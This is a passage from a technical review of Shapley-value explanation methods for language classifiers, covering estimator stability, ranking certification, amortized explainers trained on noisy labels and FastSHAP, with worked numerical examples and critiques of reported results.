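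The error then jumps to 0.82 for KS-200 and falls again with more masks. Many Yelp reviews have between 100 and 200 tokens, and a regression with barely more equations than unknowns can return very large positive or negative scores. That would explain both the jump and why the KS-200 ranking is still better than the KS-25 ranking.

Yang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.41 between squared error and ranking stability on Yelp, with p < 0.05, but write that "the correlation is not significant". By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 means that it is significant. The correlation is in the expected direction, with larger errors accompanying less stable rankings, but it is weak, accounting for about 17% of the variation. Their practical conclusion still holds, because the KS-25 row establishes it without a significance test.

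Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the same pattern in tabular data. They explained each prediction five times and compared the differences between runs with reference levels from randomly generated scores and rankings. Practically no pair of runs exceeded the reference level when they measured the straight-line distance between score vectors, but up to 49% of pairs did when they measured the overlap of the top three features, for a neural network trained on a consumer credit dataset. For that network, the single most important feature differed in 43% of pairs. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the features' scores can be small and close together for these predictions, so slight changes reorder them.

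### Why longer texts are less stable

When Yang and colleagues grouped the inputs by length, the correlation between runs had already dropped markedly at 20 tokens and kept falling as the texts got longer. The trend was the same on both datasets.

They attribute this to influential groups of words. A phrase can decide the label, so an accurate estimate needs masks that include it. They argue that as the text grows, any given phrase is less likely to appear in a sampled mask, so the model's outputs vary more. They offer this explanation as a discussion point and did not test it.

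KernelSHAP's sampling contradicts the argument for short phrases, because it shows their words together more often as the text gets longer. Two given words are both visible in 36% of masks for a 20-token text and 41% for a 150-token text. For three given words, the figures are 29% and 37%. Permutation sampling reveals "not" before "good" in half of all orders, whatever the text's length. KernelSHAP masks that show only one of two given words do become rarer, falling from 28% to 18%, and the regression cannot separate the two words' scores without them.

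The budget probably matters more. KS-200 has ten masks per token for a 20-token sentence but only 1.3 for a 150-token review. A 10-token sentence has only 1,022 partial masks, fewer than KS-2000 draws. The table also supports this explanation, since every KernelSHAP setting is less stable on Yelp, whose texts are much longer than MNLI's sentence pairs. SVS-25, whose number of evaluations grows with the length of the text, is more stable on Yelp. This isn't proof, because the two tasks differ in other ways. Keeping the number of masks per token constant would show how much of the decline in stability remains.

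Word groups still contribute to the instability, because a longer text contains more of them and each one changes the output in ways that additive scores can't reproduce. If pairs of words were the main cause, pairing each mask with its complement would remove most of the instability.

### Removing the randomness with complete layers

Fixing an estimator's random seed makes its results repeatable, but the seed is arbitrary and another one would give another ranking. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the random sampling. It groups masks into layers, where layer i holds every mask that shows exactly i features or hides exactly i. The standard KernelSHAP software fills the first layers completely and then samples at random from all the others. The paper's variant, ST-SHAP, fills layers in order until the remaining budget is too small to complete the next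 one, and samples only within that layer.

With 15 features, the first three layers contain 30, 210 and 910 masks. Given a budget of 1,200 masks, KernelSHAP fills two layers and draws the remaining 960 from layers 3 to 7. ST-SHAP fills three layers and draws the remaining 50 from layer 4. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP draws no masks at random and returns the same scores every time.

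Kelodjou and colleagues tested this on eight tabular datasets. They explained ten predictions from each dataset 20 times, keeping the four strongest features each time. They then divided the number of features that appeared in all 20 explanations by the number that appeared in at least one. For one prediction in a dataset of dry beans, KernelSHAP with 200 masks scored 0.74. ST-SHAP scored 1.0 wherever the budget matched complete layers.

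For a 150-token review, layer 1 has 300 masks and layer 2 has 22,350, about six times the evaluations of SVS-25. In practice, only the first layer is affordable for texts of this length. Its scores have a simple formula:

$$\phi_i=a_i+\frac{1}{L}\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}a_j\Bigr),\qquad a_i=\frac{v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})}{2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the average of the effect of revealing token i alone and the effect of revealing it last. The second term spreads any shortfall evenly so that the scores add up to the required total.

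For "not good" the formula gives the exact values, −0.45 and 0.05, and it handles all two-word effects correctly. Its scores for larger groups can be wrong, and a second run returns the same wrong scores. Suppose three words in a 150-token review add w to the output when all three are visible, and have no effect otherwise. Each should score w/3, but layer 1 gives each 0.497w. For a five-word group, it gives each word 0.49w instead of 0.2w.

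Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer 1 with exact values on five of the datasets. The average rank agreement, measured by Kendall's coefficient (another correlation for rankings), ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 depending on the dataset and model. They describe the ranks as "almost the same", which overstates the agreement at the lower end of that range. The scores themselves were less accurate in some cases. For a random forest on credit card data, they were on average hardly better than giving every feature the same score.

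### Certifying a ranking

Another remedy is to keep the random sampling but report only as much of the ranking as the data support. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed two tests that do this. The first checks whether the highest-scoring feature's lead over every other feature is too large to be due to chance. If so, it moves to the second feature, and it continues down the ranking until a check fails. The result is a number K, possibly zero, such that the order of the top K features is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user chooses. The second test takes K as given and certifies which features belong in the top K, but not their order. Both tests can reuse the samples from an existing explanation, so they need no further model evaluations.

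The gap between neighbouring scores determines how much sampling a certificate takes. To separate features i and j, each needs about

$$n=\Bigl(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\Bigr)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

sampled marginal effects, where σ is the standard deviation of a feature's marginal effects and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. If both standard deviations are 0.05, a gap of 0.01 between two scores takes 192 effects per feature, and a gap of 0.001 takes about 19,200. A long review has many tokens with nearly equal scores, so certifying its complete ranking is hopeless. A few leading words may stand far enough apart.

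Goldwasser and Hooker checked the tests on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features, explaining each of 30 inputs 50 times. The error rate didn't exceed α for any input. But the tests often confirmed very little. On German credit data at α = 0.05, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

Users who need a certified top K can keep sampling until the test succeeds, but they can't use the ordinary test, because repeating it after every batch makes a false positive more likely and raises the error rate above α. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms that avoid this. SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP with a stricter test that stays valid however often the user checks it. StableSHAP estimates each feature from separate samples, and when it can't separate two features, it discards their data and draws a larger fresh sample for both. It concentrates its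 evaluations on features near the top that are hard to separate, and it kept its error within α in every setting. SPRT-SHAP failed to certify the order of the top five on all the inputs in nine of ten settings.

The tests assume that the estimates are unbiased, independent and approximately normal, with known variances. KS-25 estimates for a 150-token review are badly biased, so a certificate for them would be worthless. Permutation sampling on text produces estimates that are not independent, because the effects within each order add up to a fixed total. An analyst can avoid this problem by taking the difference between two tokens' effects within each order and testing the average difference, adjusting for the number of comparisons. Any certificate applies only to the Shapley values for the chosen mask.

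### Other reasons for an explanation to change

More sampling reduces seed noise because the exact Shapley values remain the same from run to run. Other changes alter the exact values themselves:

| Source of change | What to vary | What to hold fixed | Do the exact values change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator seed | Sampled orders or masks | Model, input, mask | No |
| Mask | Padding, deletion or replacement text | Model, input | Yes |
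| Small edits | Wording of the input | Model, mask | Yes |
| Retraining | Training seed of the explained model | Training data, input, mask | Yes |

To measure any of the last three, an analyst needs several estimator seeds under each condition. Suppose two runs on the same model correlate at 0.84, while runs on two separately trained models correlate at 0.60. Retraining then accounts for the difference. If runs on the same model correlate at only 0.16, seed noise hides whatever retraining does. (An amortized explainer adds one more source, the randomness of its own training.)

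#### The mask

Replacing hidden tokens with random text adds randomness that a fixed padding token does not. One algorithm in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) fills the hidden positions with words from another randomly chosen text and draws a new text for every sampled order. It therefore estimates an average over all possible fillers, and more samples bring the estimate closer to that average. If each run instead draws a small set of fillers once and reuses it, each run estimates an average over its own set.

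Hwang and colleagues worked in the second way, with 100 randomly chosen background rows per run. Three of their four datasets have only eight to ten features, so their budget of up to 1,024 masks should cover every subset. The instability they found on those datasets probably comes from the background rows rather than mask sampling, though they caution that their protocol doesn't isolate every source. Replacing the random rows with cluster averages made the runs agree much better, but on the consumer credit data it moved the scores three to eight times as far from those computed with the full background. ST-SHAP's first layer similarly makes scores more repeatable but less accurate.

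#### Small edits

Kelodjou and colleagues distinguish stability, which requires identical inputs to receive the same explanation, from robustness, which requires similar inputs to receive similar explanations. A method must be stable to be robust, but stability isn't enough. For text, robustness is sometimes undesirable, because a small edit such as inserting "not" before "good" ought to change the explanation.

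#### Retraining

Two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate but rely on different words. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares 100 models from different training runs on a simple task that depends on one word. All reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly. Shuffling the words during fine-tuning lowered the agreement slightly. The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network without sampling masks, so estimator noise doesn't affect the comparison. Agreement may well be lower on a realistic task, where several words could support the same answer.

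Hwang and colleagues compared the two kinds of seed. On their smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning the explainer, while on the larger ones rerunning the explainer changed them more. The choice of test inputs can distort such comparisons. In an experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when each training seed had its own test set, but only 23% did when all models shared one.

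Retraining a model even once helps test whether its attributions are stable. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) uses SHAP to look for words that make exam questions work differently for different groups of people. The study fine-tuned each of its two models a second time with another seed before computing the attributions. Comparing the two runs can reveal a word that matters in only one of them, but two runs are too few to show how often this happens.

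### Measurements on decoder models

Yang and colleagues tested only BERT models. Most current language models are decoders, which read text from left to right and generate it. The recent stability measurements on decoders differ from the BERT study in their methods or in what they score.

The most detailed tests come from Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*. They adapted two decoders, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, to answer multiple-choice medical questions and attributed the models' uncertainty about an answer to the tokens of the question. They used GradientSHAP, which follows the model's gradients from reference prompts to the actual input instead of masking tokens. They checked its numerical accuracy on four synthetic questions with SmolLM3. Increasing the number of samples left the token rankings almost unchanged, with median correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 for three kinds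 of reference. The scores themselves were much less reliable. With ordinary training prompts as references, they changed by 16%, exceeding the 10% tolerance. With an all-zero reference, their sum was off by 0.64 from the difference in uncertainty it should explain, on a scale where uncertainty runs from 0 to 1.

KS-25 had the opposite problem. Its scores differed very little, and their ranking was unstable. A thorough stability test therefore compares the rankings and the values, and checks that the scores add up to the right total. This last check is uninformative for permutation sampling and KernelSHAP because their scores always add up to the right total.

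*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) covers larger decoders, using a different perturbation method with 64 altered prompts per run. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the token scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5 and 0.066 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The experiment used one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", and the standard deviations reveal little about the stability of token rankings unless the gaps between scores are known. They also combine noise from the altered prompts with any randomness in the models' replies. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how such randomness affects the guarantees of Shapley values, which assume a deterministic model.

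Chen and Guo addressed the same concern for models behind a commercial interface, whose outputs can vary between calls. For each feature, they measured how far its rank in a single explanation was from its rank by average score. The ranks were very stable where the average scores were well separated and shifted slightly where the scores were close. In their examples, they scored a few financial phrases or risk factors, which is much easier than ranking 150 tokens.

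In *ShapLoRA* (2026), three runs with different random masks agreed at 0.96 to 0.99, but the scores rank components of a fine-tuning adapter, the small set of extra weights that the method trains. This agreement doesn't show how stable token scores would be on the same model.

The sampling formulas are the same for decoders as for BERT, so KernelSHAP with fewer masks than tokens will fail on decoders too. The number of evaluations needed for a stable ranking depends on how strongly the words interact in the model. An analyst can measure this by running the chosen estimator with five seeds on a few dozen typical inputs before computing thousands of reference explanations.

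## Training a model to predict precomputed Shapley values

Once an estimator passes a stability test, its scores can serve as training labels for an amortized explainer. Yang and colleagues did this for the two BERT classifiers from their stability tests. Their labels still contained sampling error, and researchers working on images later explained which label errors this kind of training averages out and which it reproduces.

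### The model and its training

The method has four steps:

1. Compute SVS-25 scores for each training text, using the classifier's output for its predicted class.
2. Pass the text through a second BERT model, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the whole text.
3. Apply the same linear layer to every vector to get one score per token.
4. Adjust the model to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the SVS-25 scores.

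In symbols, training minimises

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{L(x)}\bigl(w^{\top}e_i(x)+b-\tilde\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $e_i(x)$ is BERT's vector for token i of text x, $\tilde\phi_i(x)$ is the token's reference score, and w and b are the weights of the linear layer. The linear layer is the same for all tokens, so any effect of context has to come through BERT's vectors.

The labels come from running the classifier, so they require no human annotation. Yang and colleagues computed SVS-25 scores for 25,000 Yelp reviews. For MNLI, they used 9,815 explanations from Thermostat, a public collection of precomputed attributions.

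The explainer receives only the text, but its scores refer to the class that the classifier predicts. When a two-class classifier returns probabilities, the Shapley values for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed. In the "not good" example, the predicted class is negative, so the labels are +0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". An explainer that produces scores for the positive class gets both signs wrong. To avoid this, it has to infer from the text which class the classifier will choose. This is hardest when the classifier is nearly undecided or makes an unusual mistake, and auditors often want explanations for those cases.

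An explainer that returns scores for every class avoids this problem, because the user can then select the scores for the predicted class. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) built the image explainers in *Stochastic Amortization* this way. They also initialized the explainers with the classifier's own weights, which made training faster and more stable. Yang and colleagues started from a general-purpose BERT, which is possible even when the classifier's weights are secret.

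### How closely the explainer matches the reference

Yang and colleagues compared every method with SVS-25, which they used in place of the exact Shapley values. For the SVS-25 row, they compared two independent runs of SVS-25.

| Method | Evaluations for a 150-token text | Spearman, Yelp | Spearman, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS-25 | 27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| KS-200 | 202 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KS-2000 | 2,002 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
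| KS-8000 | 8,002 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| SVS-2 | 301 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| SVS-3 | 451 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| SVS-5 | 751 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| SVS-25 | 3,751 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Amortized explainer | None (one pass of the explainer) | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The paper states that the explainer performs worse than KS-2000 and KS-8000. Its table supports this for KS-8000 on both datasets and for KS-2000 on MNLI, but on Yelp the explainer does better than KS-2000 (0.61 versus 0.51). Yang's (2026) dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, includes the study and repeats both the statement and the figures.

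KS-2000 is also a weak baseline on Yelp. SVS-3 reaches 0.60 with fewer than a quarter as many evaluations, so the explainer is about as accurate on Yelp as permutation sampling with three orders. On MNLI, it is about as accurate as permutation sampling with two orders.

The MNLI explainer was trained on less than half as many labels, which Yang and colleagues mention when they report its result. The task is probably also harder to amortize. In a restaurant review, "delicious" usually supports a positive label whatever else the review contains. In MNLI, a word's contribution often depends on whether the other sentence confirms or contradicts it, so the explainer has to learn how the classifier compares two sentences.

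### How many labelled texts the explainer needs

Yang and colleagues also trained explainers on subsets of the data and found that about 5,000 Yelp reviews, roughly 25% of the training examples, were sufficient. This implies a training set of about 20,000 reviews, so they presumably kept the remaining 5,000 labelled reviews for validation and testing.

They then trained five explainers at each data size and compared the rankings those explainers produced:

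| Share of training data | Spearman between explainers, Yelp | Spearman between explainers, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The paper describes the explainer as stable with only 10% of the data. But the Yelp explainers barely reach an agreement of 0.40, the lowest the paper accepts for a sampling method. Agreement is much higher with 30% of the data, and further data brings smaller gains.

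At 100% of the training data, all five explainers learn from the same texts and differ only in the randomness of training, such as the starting weights of the output layer. Yet their agreement on Yelp is 0.76, lower than the 0.84 between two runs of SVS-25. A developer who retrains the explainer will therefore get a somewhat different ranking. Averaging the predictions of several explainers should reduce this variation, and it requires no new labels and only one extra pass per explainer.

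### Why noisy labels can be enough

An SVS-25 label differs from the exact Shapley value by a random amount. The explainer can learn this error if it does not average out.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the exact scores for text x, $\tilde\phi(x)$ the sampled labels and $\phi_\theta(x)$ the explainer's predictions. Covert and colleagues distinguish two losses:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi(x)\|^2,\qquad \tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\|\phi_\theta(x)-\tilde\phi(x)\|^2.$$

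The researcher wants a small $\mathcal L$, the true loss, but can only train on $\tilde{\mathcal L}$, the noisy-label loss. Two properties of the labels connect them. The bias B is the squared distance between the average label for a text and the exact scores. The variance N is the average squared distance between a single label and that average label. Both are averages over texts. The two losses then satisfy

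$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)-N}-\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2\le\mathcal L(\theta)\le\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)-N}+\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. For a given text, the cross terms involving the random part of the label average to zero, so $\tilde{\mathcal L}-N$ is the squared distance from the prediction to the average label. The average label is at a distance √B from the exact scores. The distance from the prediction to the exact scores therefore lies between the difference and the sum of these two distances.

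If the labels are unbiased, B is zero and the inequality becomes $\mathcal L=\tilde{\mathcal L}-N$. The two losses then differ by the constant N, so the same explainer minimises both. If B isn't zero, perfect training makes the predictions equal the average label, and the true loss equals B.

Suppose a researcher labels "not good" many times, using one random token order each time and the model's output for the positive class. Half the labels are −0.1 for "not" and −0.3 for "good", and the other half are −0.8 and +0.4. The prediction that minimises the average squared difference from these labels is their mean, −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", which equals the exact Shapley values. This prediction has zero error against the exact values, although its squared error against each noisy label is 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245.

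Now suppose the software always reveals the tokens from left to right. The labels are then always −0.1 and −0.3, again with a squared error of 0.245. The explainer can reproduce these labels perfectly, so the training loss falls to zero while the true loss remains at 0.245. The training loss is therefore lower in the case where the explainer is wrong.

Resetting the random seed before each text can have a similar effect. All texts of the same length then get the same orders, and the explainer can learn the resulting errors as part of the scores. The software should therefore set the seed only once, before the first text.

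An explainer trained on KS-25 labels would also learn their bias towards giving every token an equal share. For an exactly additive classifier, the explainer's scores would be much too similar to each other but in the right order. Language models aren't additive, so the order may also be wrong.

#### The effect of label variance

In practice, each text usually has only one label, so the averaging has to happen across texts. This works only if the explainer gives similar scores to words in similar contexts. The higher the variance of the labels, the more examples the explainer needs.

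Covert and colleagues prove a bound for the simplest case, a linear explainer trained by stochastic gradient descent (adjusting the weights a little after each example). With unbiased labels, the expected true loss after T steps is at most

$$\frac{c\,(N_q+R)}{T+1}.$$

Here $N_q$ is the label variance, weighted towards inputs with large numerical representations. The constants c and R depend on the distribution of inputs, and R also depends on how large the explainer's weights can become. The bound falls towards zero as T grows, whatever the variance. If the variance quadruples, four times as many steps are always enough to keep the same bound.

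The theorem assumes a linear model. BERT isn't linear, and Covert and colleagues only expect the general conclusion to carry over. The theorem also assumes new labels at every step, but real training passes over a fixed set of labels several times, and a large network can memorise their random errors. Covert and colleagues also warn that very noisy labels can prevent effective training.

Early stopping limits memorisation, and the validation labels used to choose the stopping point don't need to be accurate. For these labels, Covert and colleagues used independent estimates, each computed with as many samples as a training label. Unbiased noise adds the same N to every candidate's expected validation loss, so the candidate with the lowest noisy loss is still likely to be the best.

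### A squared error that is too small

The same analysis gives a minimum for the error against noisy reference scores. On texts outside the training set, no explainer can predict the random part of the reference, so an explainer's expected squared error is at least N, the variance of that part. N is half the average squared difference between two independent runs. For SVS-25 on Yelp, that difference is 6.64 × 10⁻³, so the minimum is 3.32 × 10⁻³.

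Yang and colleagues report a squared error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁶ for their explainer, about 740 times below this minimum. The two figures can't be squared errors on the same scale. If the explainer learned and predicted scores divided by a constant, that constant would have to be at least 27 to account for the gap. The chapter in Yang's dissertation repeats the figure and doesn't describe any rescaling, so a reporting error is also possible. In either case, the figure doesn't support the paper's claim that the explainer has the lowest squared error of all the methods on Yelp. The correlation of 0.61 is a separate result, and dividing all scores by a positive constant wouldn't change it.

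On MNLI, the explainer's reported error is 9.59 × 10⁻³ and the minimum is 9.50 × 10⁻³. Taken literally, these figures mean the explainer predicts the average SVS-25 score almost perfectly. That is hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.42, unless nearly all the tokens it ranks wrongly have scores close to zero.

### Tests of noisy labels on images

Covert and colleagues tested their stochastic amortization approach on ImageNette, a dataset of photographs from ten classes. They divided each image into 196 patches, which take the place of tokens, and hid a patch by setting it to zero. They had first fine-tuned the classifier on randomly masked images, so these inputs were less unusual for it than a review with half its tokens replaced by padding is for an ordinary text classifier.

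Each of the 9,469 training images received one noisy label, computed by KernelSHAP with 512 masks, or about 2.6 per patch. These labels were very inaccurate, but the explainer trained on them was far more accurate. Its squared error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with about 20,000 masks, roughly 40 times as many as each label used. Covert and colleagues used KernelSHAP with a million masks on 100 images as a substitute for exact values.

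They also asked whether it would be better to use the training computation for more masks. One pass over the training images used as much computation as 3.65 extra classifier evaluations per image, so 50 passes used as much as about 183. To equalize total computation, they compared KernelSHAP with 2,440 masks per image against an explainer trained on labels computed with 2,257 masks per image. The explainer had lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size.

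The explainer succeeded with only 250 images in this comparison partly because it scored the same images it was trained on, and the aim was to improve explanations that were already partly computed. An auditor with 250 reviews could likewise use the method as a final step to remove noise. Explaining new inputs requires the explainer to generalise, but on new images it still beat KernelSHAP at equal computation for most dataset sizes.

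Bias in the labels mattered as much as the theory predicts. Covert and colleagues trained explainers on labels from KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and SGD-Shapley. SGD-Shapley solves the KernelSHAP regression approximately by gradient descent and has a substantial bias. It often had the lowest squared error of the three, but the explainer trained on its labels was worse than the labels themselves on all four measures: squared error, two kinds of correlation, and how often the scores had the right sign. The explainers trained on labels from the other two estimators improved on their labels. Choosing the estimator with the lowest squared error can therefore produce the worst explainer.

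A low squared error doesn't guarantee that an explainer's rankings are good. Covert and colleagues also amortized Banzhaf values, which, unlike Shapley values, weight all subsets equally. These values varied so much in size between images that a few images with large values dominated the training. The explainer had a lower squared error than its labels, but its rankings were worse. Rescaling each image's labels to the same overall size improved the rankings but increased the squared error.

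Shapley values were easier to learn because efficiency fixes their sum and keeps their scale fairly consistent from image to image. Texts may not fully share this advantage, because they vary in length while every image has 196 patches. If 20 tokens divide a given total evenly, the sum of their squared scores is 7.5 times what it would be for 150 tokens. Squared-error training may therefore give too much weight to short texts. For future work, Yang and colleagues suggest a loss based on sorting, which would train the ranking directly.

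### Many noisy labels or fewer accurate ones

The 5,000 Yelp labels use 25 orders each, or 125,000 in total. The same number of orders could instead cover 125,000 reviews with one order each. For 150-token reviews, this would take only 0.6% more evaluations, because each additional review needs its own evaluation of the fully masked input.

The bound for linear explainers favours the larger set. Suppose the researcher can afford K orders and uses m of them for each text. The labels then have a variance of $N_1/m$, where $N_1$ is the variance with one order, and there are K/m texts to train on. Putting both into the bound gives approximately

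$$\frac{c\,(N_1+mR)}{K}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on m, because the explainer averages over K orders in total however the researcher divides them among texts. The second term grows with m, because fewer texts give the explainer less variety to learn from. The bound with 25 orders per text is up to 25 times the bound with one order, with a ratio close to 1 if sampling noise dominates and close to 25 if differences between texts dominate. These bounds are upper limits, so the actual errors may not differ by the same factor.

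Pairing each order with its reverse removes the noise from two-word combinations. If these combinations cause most of the noise, 62,500 reviews with one order and its reverse each could be better than 125,000 reviews with a single order each.

The larger set requires 125,000 texts similar to those the classifier will see, which a busy review site has but a hospital department may not. Each pass over the data also takes 25 times as long. If training uses the same computation per text as in the image experiments, one pass over the larger set uses about 2.4% as much computation as the labels. A few passes are practical, but 50 would use more computation than computing the labels did.

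Yang and colleagues tested only part of this choice on text, varying the number of texts but keeping 25 orders for each. Covert and colleagues tested noisy labels on images and tables but left the choice between many noisy labels and fewer accurate ones to future work. Their closest evidence comes from a different task, in which a model predicts how much each training example contributes to a classifier's accuracy. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, labels based on five samples had a correlation of 0.58 with near-exact scores, and predictions learned from those labels had a correlation of 0.81.

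A researcher who has stored the effects from each of the 25 orders used for every SVS-25 score can test whether to label more texts with fewer orders, without running the classifier again. With 25,000 labelled reviews, they can train one explainer on a single order from every review and another on all 25 orders from 1,000 reviews, so that both use 25,000 orders. If the first explainer matches SVS-25 more closely on held-out reviews, future labels should use fewer orders and more texts.

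### When training pays for itself

The explainer recovers the 255 hours spent on 5,000 SVS-25 labels only as it replaces direct estimates for new reviews. The number of explanations needed is the labelling time divided by the time saved on each one, counting 0.05 seconds for the explainer:

| Direct method | Spearman with SVS-25, Yelp | Seconds per review | Explanations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
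| KS-200 | 0.24 | 3.47 | 269,000 |
| KS-2000 | 0.51 | 33.40 | 27,500 |
| SVS-3 | 0.60 | 22.0 | 42,000 |
| SVS-5 | 0.69 | 36.7 | 25,000 |
| SVS-25 | 0.84 | 183.72 | 5,000 |

The times for SVS-3 and SVS-5 are based on the assumption that permutation sampling time is proportional to the number of orders. SVS-3 is the fairest comparison because it matches the explainer's accuracy. The break-even point of 5,000 against SVS-25 looks much better, but users who switched from SVS-25 to the explainer would lose a large part of the accuracy.

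The advertised speed-up of up to 60 times compares the explainer with KS-200, whose correlation with the reference is only 0.24. The explainer is about 440 times faster per review than SVS-3, so the advertised figure understates the speed-up at equal accuracy. Neither figure includes labelling time.

Several assumptions affect the break-even point:

- **Accuracy with 5,000 labels.** The correlation of 0.61 probably comes from the full training set of about 20,000 reviews. Labelling all of them takes about 1,020 hours and raises the break-even point against SVS-3 to 167,000 explanations.
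- **Software.** Per evaluation, KernelSHAP ran about three times as fast as permutation sampling in these measurements. If permutation sampling ran at KernelSHAP's speed, the break-even point against KS-2000 would fall to about 9,400 for 150-token reviews. The figure for SVS-3 would hardly change, because the labels and the direct estimates would speed up together.
- **Training time.** The table leaves it out. At the cost measured on images, 50 passes would add about 5% to the labelling cost.

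The calculation is less favourable on MNLI, where computing the 9,815 labels at the measured speed would take about 349 hours and the resulting explainer is only about as accurate as SVS-2. The explainer would have to produce about 123,000 explanations to break even. Yang and colleagues didn't have to compute the labels because Thermostat already contained them, but no such collection exists for a company's private classifier.

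Some users will accept more total computing time in exchange for faster explanations. For example, a website that shows an explanation beside each prediction can make its visitors wait 50 milliseconds, but not 22 seconds. For everyone else, reducing the labelling time matters most. If 25,000 reviews with one order each were enough, the labels would take about 51 hours to compute, and the explainer would use less total computing time than SVS-3 after roughly 8,400 explanations.

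## Training without precomputed Shapley values

FastSHAP (Jethani and colleagues) trains the explainer directly on the explained model's outputs for masked inputs, so it doesn't need precomputed Shapley values as labels. It works well on tabular data and images. It performed poorly when Yang and colleagues adapted it to text, but the way they had to train it is a more likely cause than its training objective.

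### The FastSHAP objective

KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for every text. FastSHAP uses the same regression as the loss function of a single network that scores all texts:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{S}\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x)\Bigr)^2$$

Here $v_x(S)$ is the model's output for text x when only the tokens in S are visible, and $\phi_{\theta,i}(x)$ is the explainer's score for token i. Each training step draws a text and samples a mask with KernelSHAP's probabilities. The visible tokens' scores should add up to $v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset)$, the difference between the model's outputs on the masked text and on the fully masked text. The loss is the squared difference between the sum of those scores and this target.

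The loss is an average over texts, so a sufficiently flexible explainer can minimise each text's term separately. If the scores must add up to $v_x(N)-v_x(\emptyset)$, each term is the KernelSHAP regression loss over all subsets, which the exact Shapley values minimise. Jethani and colleagues note that reaching this solution requires enough data, perfect optimisation and a network that can represent it.

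Even the exact values leave some loss, because additive scores can't reproduce the effects of word combinations. What matters is the loss above this minimum. For scores $\hat\phi$ with the correct total, it works out as

$$\mathcal L_x(\hat\phi)-\mathcal L_x(\phi)=\frac{\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2}{2H_{L-1}},\qquad H_{L-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{L-1}.$$

For texts of a given length, FastSHAP therefore minimises the same squared error as training on exact labels, multiplied by a constant. Covert and colleagues warn that the objective may become less effective with many features, because this kind of constant approaches zero as the number of features grows. But the constant shrinks slowly, from 0.14 for 20 tokens to 0.09 for 150 and 0.07 for 512.

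### Enforcing the correct total

A network's raw scores rarely add up to the required total. FastSHAP divides the shortfall equally among the tokens:

$$\phi_i^{\text{eff}}=\phi_i+\frac1L\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_j\phi_j\Bigr)$$

This moves the scores to the nearest point with the correct total. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error over all tokens falls by the squared length of the move, although an individual token's score can become less accurate. Correcting the scores for a new text requires the model's output on the full text, which the user usually already has, and on the fully masked text. If the mask is padding, the second output is the same for all texts of the same length.

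Jethani and colleagues tested the correction on census data. The average distance from the reference scores was 0.050 without it, 0.041 when they applied it only to finished predictions, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. They also tried penalising scores that added up to the wrong total, but this generally made the scores less accurate.

They left out both measures for images and still obtained good results. This can work because, without the regression's constraint, a perfectly trained explainer shifts all the scores for an input by the same amount (0.35 for "not good"), which leaves their ranking unchanged. The image tests used only rankings.

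### One training step with three tokens

The "not good" example can be extended to "not good overall", where "overall" has no effect in any context. The exact Shapley values for "not", "good" and "overall" are −0.45, +0.05 and 0. An explainer partway through training might predict −0.2, +0.1 and 0, which add up to −0.1 instead of −0.4.

1. **Correct the total.** The shortfall is −0.3, so each score falls by 0.1, giving −0.3, 0 and −0.1.
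2. **Draw a mask.** Suppose it shows "good" and "overall". The classifier returns 0.9, which is 0.4 above the fully masked output of 0.5. The visible scores add up to −0.1, so the gap is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25.
3. **Add the complementary mask.** With only "not" visible, the classifier returns 0.4, a change of −0.1. The score for "not" is −0.3, so the gap is 0.2 and the loss is 0.04.
4. **Update the explainer.** Average the two losses and adjust the predictions to reduce them.

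Real training changes the network's weights, but we can see the effect by moving the three scores directly, by half the gradient:

| Stage | "not" | "good" | "overall" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.065 |
| After correcting the total | −0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.035 |
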